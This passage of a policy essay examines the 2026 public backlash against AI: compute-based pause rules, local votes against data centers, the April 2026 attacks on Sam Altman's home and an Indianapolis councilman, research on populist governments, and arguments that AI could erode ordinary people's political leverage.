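so about as much as a one-year freeze on computing power, without blocking a single building. Companies would have to record every large computing job for auditors, and Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Someone also has to decide what counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would exempt narrow safety research and outside access to models, and would rather restrict some harmless work than let dangerous work through.

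An international pause also depends on countries being able to detect secret projects. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user calls Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large data centers, because smaller, less visible ones may be enough. Another user replies that the strongest Claude models may still have needed more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, since Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of them. Even if the first user is right, a treaty could delay dangerous AI, but it might have to end sooner than its supporters hope.

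These details matter more for a populist law than for most. Voters can demand a pause, but they won't choose how to measure it, and a legislature in a hurry would probably copy the 10²⁶ threshold from existing laws. That threshold would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Sanders and Casar's bill would avoid this mistake because it defines superintelligence by ability and lets a regulator write the detailed rules. A popular movement that passed a bill like theirs and left the measurements to experts could do more for safety than all the local data center bans together.

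### Public ownership and rules on layoffs

A public stake would reduce catastrophic risk only if the government's representatives wanted it to. They could use their votes to delay a model that failed its safety tests, but a government that depended on the fund's payments might not want a pause.

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of a scenario that gives some idea of what could happen if ownership turned into control. In this scenario, a US National Project, the government runs the development of advanced AI and races to stay ahead of other countries. They rate the risk of misuse as low because few people would have access to the models, but they rate the risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and losing control of AI as high. Sanders's plan does not call for such a race, but a later president could start one using voting rights that a movement against AI had won.

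Rules on layoffs affect catastrophic risk least directly. If employers had to compensate the workers they replaced, or get their consent first, they would buy less AI, and AI companies would have less money for research. Fewer businesses would also come to depend on AI, and Barnett's *The Closing Window* treats dependence as one of the things that will make a later halt harder. Both effects would be slow, and neither would stop AI companies from using their systems to build the next ones.

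Successful layoff rules could also weaken the alliance behind other safety laws. Workers who felt secure in their jobs would have less reason to support a pause, and people who fear the technology would again have to win votes mostly by talking about extinction. Those who fear the technology would do better to get their rules into the same bill as the layoff rules, as Sanders did with the data center moratorium, than to wait for a later bill.

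## Whether a backlash would strengthen or weaken democracy

A law that makes AI safer can still harm democracy, depending on how it comes about. Democracy requires at least that elections, courts and the press are free enough for a government to lose power, and that the wishes of ordinary people affect what the government does. A backlash could give ordinary people more influence over the government but weaken those institutions, for example if a popular leader stopped the AI companies by ignoring the courts.

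### Local votes against large companies

One view is that the backlash is democracy working as it should. AI companies are among the richest organizations in the world, and few people have any say in what they build. But a data center needs a permit, and the officials who grant it answer to local voters. In Festus, Missouri, a town of 12,000, voters ousted all four incumbents on the city council after it approved a data center, according to ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026). ACLED, which tracks protests and political violence, counted almost 75 demonstrations against data centers in the first four months of 2026, more than 40% of them in April.

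The local ballot measures in November are the best evidence for this view. Limits on data centers won almost everywhere, in both Republican and Democratic areas, after ordinary campaigns. Most of the measures don't look populist in Mudde's sense, since a moratorium or a size limit leaves room to bargain with a developer. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, overruled their council, but they used a legal petition, and they can change their minds in a later vote.

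Support from both parties makes the results more secure. If only Democrats wanted a restriction, Republicans would have a reason to call the vote illegitimate, or to repeal the restriction if they won the next election. When most voters in both parties want it, neither party gains much by attacking the result. This advantage may not last, because Democrats have been turning against data centers faster than Republicans.

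However, the votes gave people much more power over land than over AI. Jasmine Sun, who writes jasmi.news, points out that most people know nobody who works at an AI company or on AI regulation, so they "grasp at whatever leverage they can get". A woman worried about her daughter's career may vote against a data center because it is the only question about AI on her ballot, but winning that vote would not change her daughter's prospects.

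Higher levels of government can also overrule local ones. In April, Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium. An elected governor's veto is itself part of democracy, so that case doesn't show much. The case of Saline Township, Michigan, is more troubling. According to the Miami Herald, the township board voted against rezoning farmland for a 1.4-gigawatt data center that OpenAI and Oracle wanted. The dispute ended in a settlement, and construction went ahead. In May the township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned because of death threats connected with the project.

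### The attacks of April 2026

Threats like these support the opposite view, that a backlash endangers democracy. In April 2026 they turned into violence twice in one week.

Early on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the driveway gate. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document called "Your Last Warning" that called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him.

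Moreno-Gama's writings that investigators and reporters have described are mostly about human extinction and much less about jobs, but they also have a populist side. In a passage quoted by jasmi.news, Moreno-Gama accused AI executives of gambling with other people's lives and told readers that the executives were "almost nothing like you".

His lawyers point instead to his mental health. At a bail hearing, they said that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis (Courthouse News, *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail, partly because he appeared to have planned the attack for a long time. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. In July, one of his lawyers said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing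 for August 19 (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Police were looking into whether a young woman who had called his hotel had helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

If the charges are true, both explanations could be right. His beliefs would explain why he chose Altman, and his illness might help explain why he acted on beliefs that many other people hold peacefully.

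Much less is known about the other attack. On April 6, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data center in his district the week before. The bullets landed a few steps from the table where his 8-year-old son plays, according to The Spokesman-Review, and the attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers". Police called the shooting isolated and targeted. ACLED still described the attacker as unidentified in its May overview. The note makes opposition to the data center the most likely motive, but it doesn't show whether the attacker lived nearby or belonged to a group.

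Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two more people over a shooting near Altman's home. Sun counts the shooting as a second attack on him, but *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman. The shooting is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

Some of this violence might have happened without AI. ACLED describes lone attackers as the main threat to American political figures, and blames polarization and easy access to guns. Someone who would once have attacked a politician may now choose an AI executive. In Europe, some attackers are organized. The Volcano Group, a far-left group in Germany, sabotaged a Tesla factory out of opposition to Elon Musk. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) sees a fragmented but converging trend in recent attacks on both continents, including arson by an anarchist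 cell in November 2025.

### Whether lost faith in politics explains the violence

*Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) argues that AI is creating conditions that have often preceded political violence. It describes economic grievances, such as lost jobs and the concentration of wealth; grievances against the state, which may fail to regulate AI or may use it for surveillance and war; and personal grievances, such as the loss of a community or direct harm from an AI system.

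An "accountability gap" makes all three worse. When an algorithm denies someone a benefit, no official made the decision, and the people who designed the algorithm months earlier knew nothing about the claimant, so the claimant has nobody obvious to blame. Veilleux-Lepage expects the anger to move to visible targets, such as a famous executive, a local councilor or a power substation. The speed of AI adds to the problem because courts, regulators and welfare systems take years to adapt. A few people may then decide that no lawful remedy exists and turn to violence.

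The targets in April fit this description, but the paper discusses both attacks, so it did not predict them. They are also poor examples of the accountability gap, because neither target was a substitute for an unknown decision-maker. Gibson had publicly supported a particular data center, and Altman runs one of the companies that the accused man feared. The theory may yet explain attacks by people who have lost a job or a benefit to an automated system, but neither April attack is known to be of that kind.

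Veilleux-Lepage also admits that a very common grievance can't explain a very rare act. Hundreds of millions of people have worries like these, but fewer than a handful have allegedly attacked anyone. The paper therefore treats grievance as necessary but far from sufficient for this kind of violence, and does not try to forecast how much will occur.

Sun connects the attacks to a wider loss of faith in democratic institutions. She describes obstruction, cancel culture and terrorism as the forms politics takes once people lose that faith. American trust is low. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, cites surveys in which 17% trusted the federal government to do the right thing at least most of the time, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI.

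But someone who blocks a data center through a council or a referendum is using democratic institutions. About seven months after Sun wrote, some 260,000 people voted on such measures. People can distrust Washington and still believe a vote in their own town counts. Her explanation may fit a few violent people, but not most of the movement.

The government's reaction to violence could harm democracy more than the violence itself. Abrams writes that law enforcement has begun monitoring local opposition to data centers as a possible threat to national security. If people who speak at zoning meetings end up in police files, their neighbors may stay home. Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating critics of AI as extremists would convince more of them that lawful politics is closed to them. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) and the Lowy Institute's *When technology becomes target political violence*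 also warn against treating critics this way. The Lowy Institute describes the protest groups Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of real public concern.

Abrams wants the police to look only for signs of violent intent and politicians to respond to the complaints, for instance with data center moratoriums like those 14 states were considering in June. A concession soon after an attack could encourage the next attacker. The risk seems small here because many states already had such proposals before either attack.

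Violence doesn't always weaken democracy, and fear of the Swing riots may have helped to pass Britain's Reform Act of 1832. But opponents of AI, unlike the rioters, have been winning with their votes, so violence would probably lose them support.

### What populists have done in office

A movement can also obey the law until it wins an election and then damage democracy. In *Governing AI's Creative Destruction*, Ozturk (2026) warns that job losses and insecurity could give authoritarian populists an opportunity, while AI surveillance makes governments harder to hold to account.

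The best evidence on populists in power comes from *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), by the economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch. They studied 60 countries from 1900 to 2020 and identified 51 presidents and prime ministers who built their politics on a conflict between the people and an elite.

Populists often take office when the economy is already in trouble, so comparing them directly with other governments would be unfair. The researchers instead compared each country with a weighted mix of other countries. In an invented example, a country's growth before the populist took office might closely match 60% of Portugal's plus 40% of Chile's. If the country then falls behind that mix, the gap is the estimated effect of populist rule. The estimate can still be wrong if something else, such as a war, affected the country at the same time.

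After 15 years, income per person was about 10% lower than in the artificial twin. In yearly terms,

0.9^(1/15) ≈ 0.993,

so a country that would have grown by 2% a year grew by about 1.3%. The losses occurred under both left-wing and right-wing leaders. Checks on the leaders' power, such as independent courts and a free press, also tended to weaken. For democracy, that is the more serious result.

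The implications for a movement with one main issue are less clear, because the study covers leaders who governed whole countries. Such a movement can get much of what it wants without its leader governing the country, as the German Greens and the American Populists of the 1890s did. Passing a moratorium through the existing parties does not put a populist in charge of the army or the courts.

The economic estimate is especially hard to apply to AI. Populist governments have often raised tariffs and let debt or inflation rise, but restricting AI doesn't require any of these. The country would instead lose the growth it would have had from AI, and we can't estimate that loss from the history of populism. It could be much more than 10% over 15 years if AI turns out as powerful as its builders expect, or close to nothing if other countries share their inventions.

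The finding about institutions is easier to apply. A president who had promised to break the AI companies would face opposition from judges almost immediately. Under Sanders's plan, for example, the owners would probably sue to keep their shares. If they won, the president could rewrite the law and pay for the shares, or could tell voters that corrupt judges were protecting billionaires. Populists are more tempted than other politicians to attack the judges, because they claim to speak for the whole people. Such a president would also control the army, the budget and the export rules that can keep an AI model off the market. The movement would have to trust its leader on every other issue too, because a president can't govern on AI alone.

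However, the list of 51 populists includes Donald Trump, who wants AI to develop quickly. In the US, opposing AI companies currently means opposing a populist government. The danger to courts and elections therefore depends less on what a movement thinks of AI than on whether its supporters would abandon a leader who broke the rules. Supporters could do that more easily in a movement of hundreds of local campaigns than in one built around a single politician.

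### If no effective backlash comes

Other writers worry more that the public will fail to push back at all. Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek make an economic version of this argument in *AI's Economic Peril* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023). They think AI could reduce the demand for labor and concentrate profits in a few companies, which would increase inequality. Rich people and companies could then use their money to influence politics and get policies that make them richer still, while people who are losing out may stop believing that democracy works for them. A democracy weakened in this way would do less to reduce inequality.

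Bell and Korinek want to break this cycle early by steering AI toward tools that help workers and by sharing the gains more widely. If they are right, a backlash that wins a fairer distribution in the next few years could protect democracy, while supporters of one that comes after a decade of growing inequality may be more willing to accept an authoritarian.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil. A government that depends on taxing its workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, but oil revenue lets it neglect them and still pay its soldiers, as many oil-funded governments have done. Drago and Laine think that AI able to do most work would give governments and companies everywhere the same choice.

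In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without a coup or a hostile AI. States have listened to people partly because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies have needed workers and customers. Each time an AI system takes over one of these roles, people lose a little influence, though the decision to use it may look sensible. Losses in one part of society can also add to losses in another. For example, a company that no longer needs many of its workers can spend the savings on lobbying for laws that let it replace the rest.

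Owners, skilled professionals and workers have always depended on one another. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that the advanced economies built their welfare states to prevent a socialist revolution, which became a threat with the industrial revolution. If AI and robots could supply both production and military force, the elite would have no such reason to support a basic income and might try to undo older reforms such as public education. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome.

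These arguments imply that a backlash would have to come while people's labor is still needed, because withholding it gives them little leverage after that. Suppose an office's staff produce $10 million worth of work a year. If nobody can replace them, a one-month strike costs their employer about $830,000. If AI can do 90% of the work, the same strike costs about $83,000, and the employer can afford to wait for it to end.

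### Power that does not depend on wages

But people have other kinds of power, some of which don't depend on earning a wage. Retired people can't strike, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because retirees vote in large numbers. An unemployed person can also sue a company or speak against its permit. The table separates the kinds of power that depend on people's labor from those that don't.

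| Source of power | Does it depend on labor? | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Yes | Employers replace the strikers with AI |
| Taxes on wages | Yes | The government comes to rely on taxes from AI companies |
| Service in the army and police | Yes | Machines carry out orders that people might refuse |
| Votes | No | The government manipulates elections or ignores the results |
| Courts | No | The government disobeys rulings |
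| Local permits | No | Companies already have the sites they need, or a higher authority overrules the town |

This reply shows that mass unemployment would not immediately leave people powerless. It is less reassuring about the long run, because votes and court rulings depend indirectly on labor. A ruling has force only if officials carry it out, and a president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers and police who will go along. If machines could do those jobs, fewer people would be able to refuse. Pensioners are also a limited example, because they live among working people, many of whom are their children and expect pensions of their own.

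Experience with oil supports both sides. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it stayed one while putting much of the money into a public wealth fund. Several monarchies on the Persian Gulf have used oil money to avoid sharing power. So income that doesn't depend on workers need not destroy a democracy, but it probably makes one harder to create. AI that replaced most workers would be a much harder test for a democracy than oil was for Norway, which still needs people for almost everything except producing oil.

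The US in 2026 is only an easy test of whether voters keep their influence when wages fall as a share of the economy, because wages were still more than half of it. That share was a record low, according to the figures Reich cites, yet voters won almost every local fight over data centers and gave Congress to the opposition party. These results show that ordinary people had not yet lost their influence, which few of these writers would dispute.

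Local control over permits may lose its value before the public's other powers that don't depend on wages. A town can refuse a new data center, but closing one that is already running is much harder. Once the companies have enough computing power, they will need fewer permits. Voters who fear losing their influence therefore have a reason to turn it into lasting rights while the companies still need their land and labor. Payments that Congress must approve every year, as in Sanders's bill, would leave people dependent on politicians who might no longer need them. Shares that people owned directly would be harder to take away.
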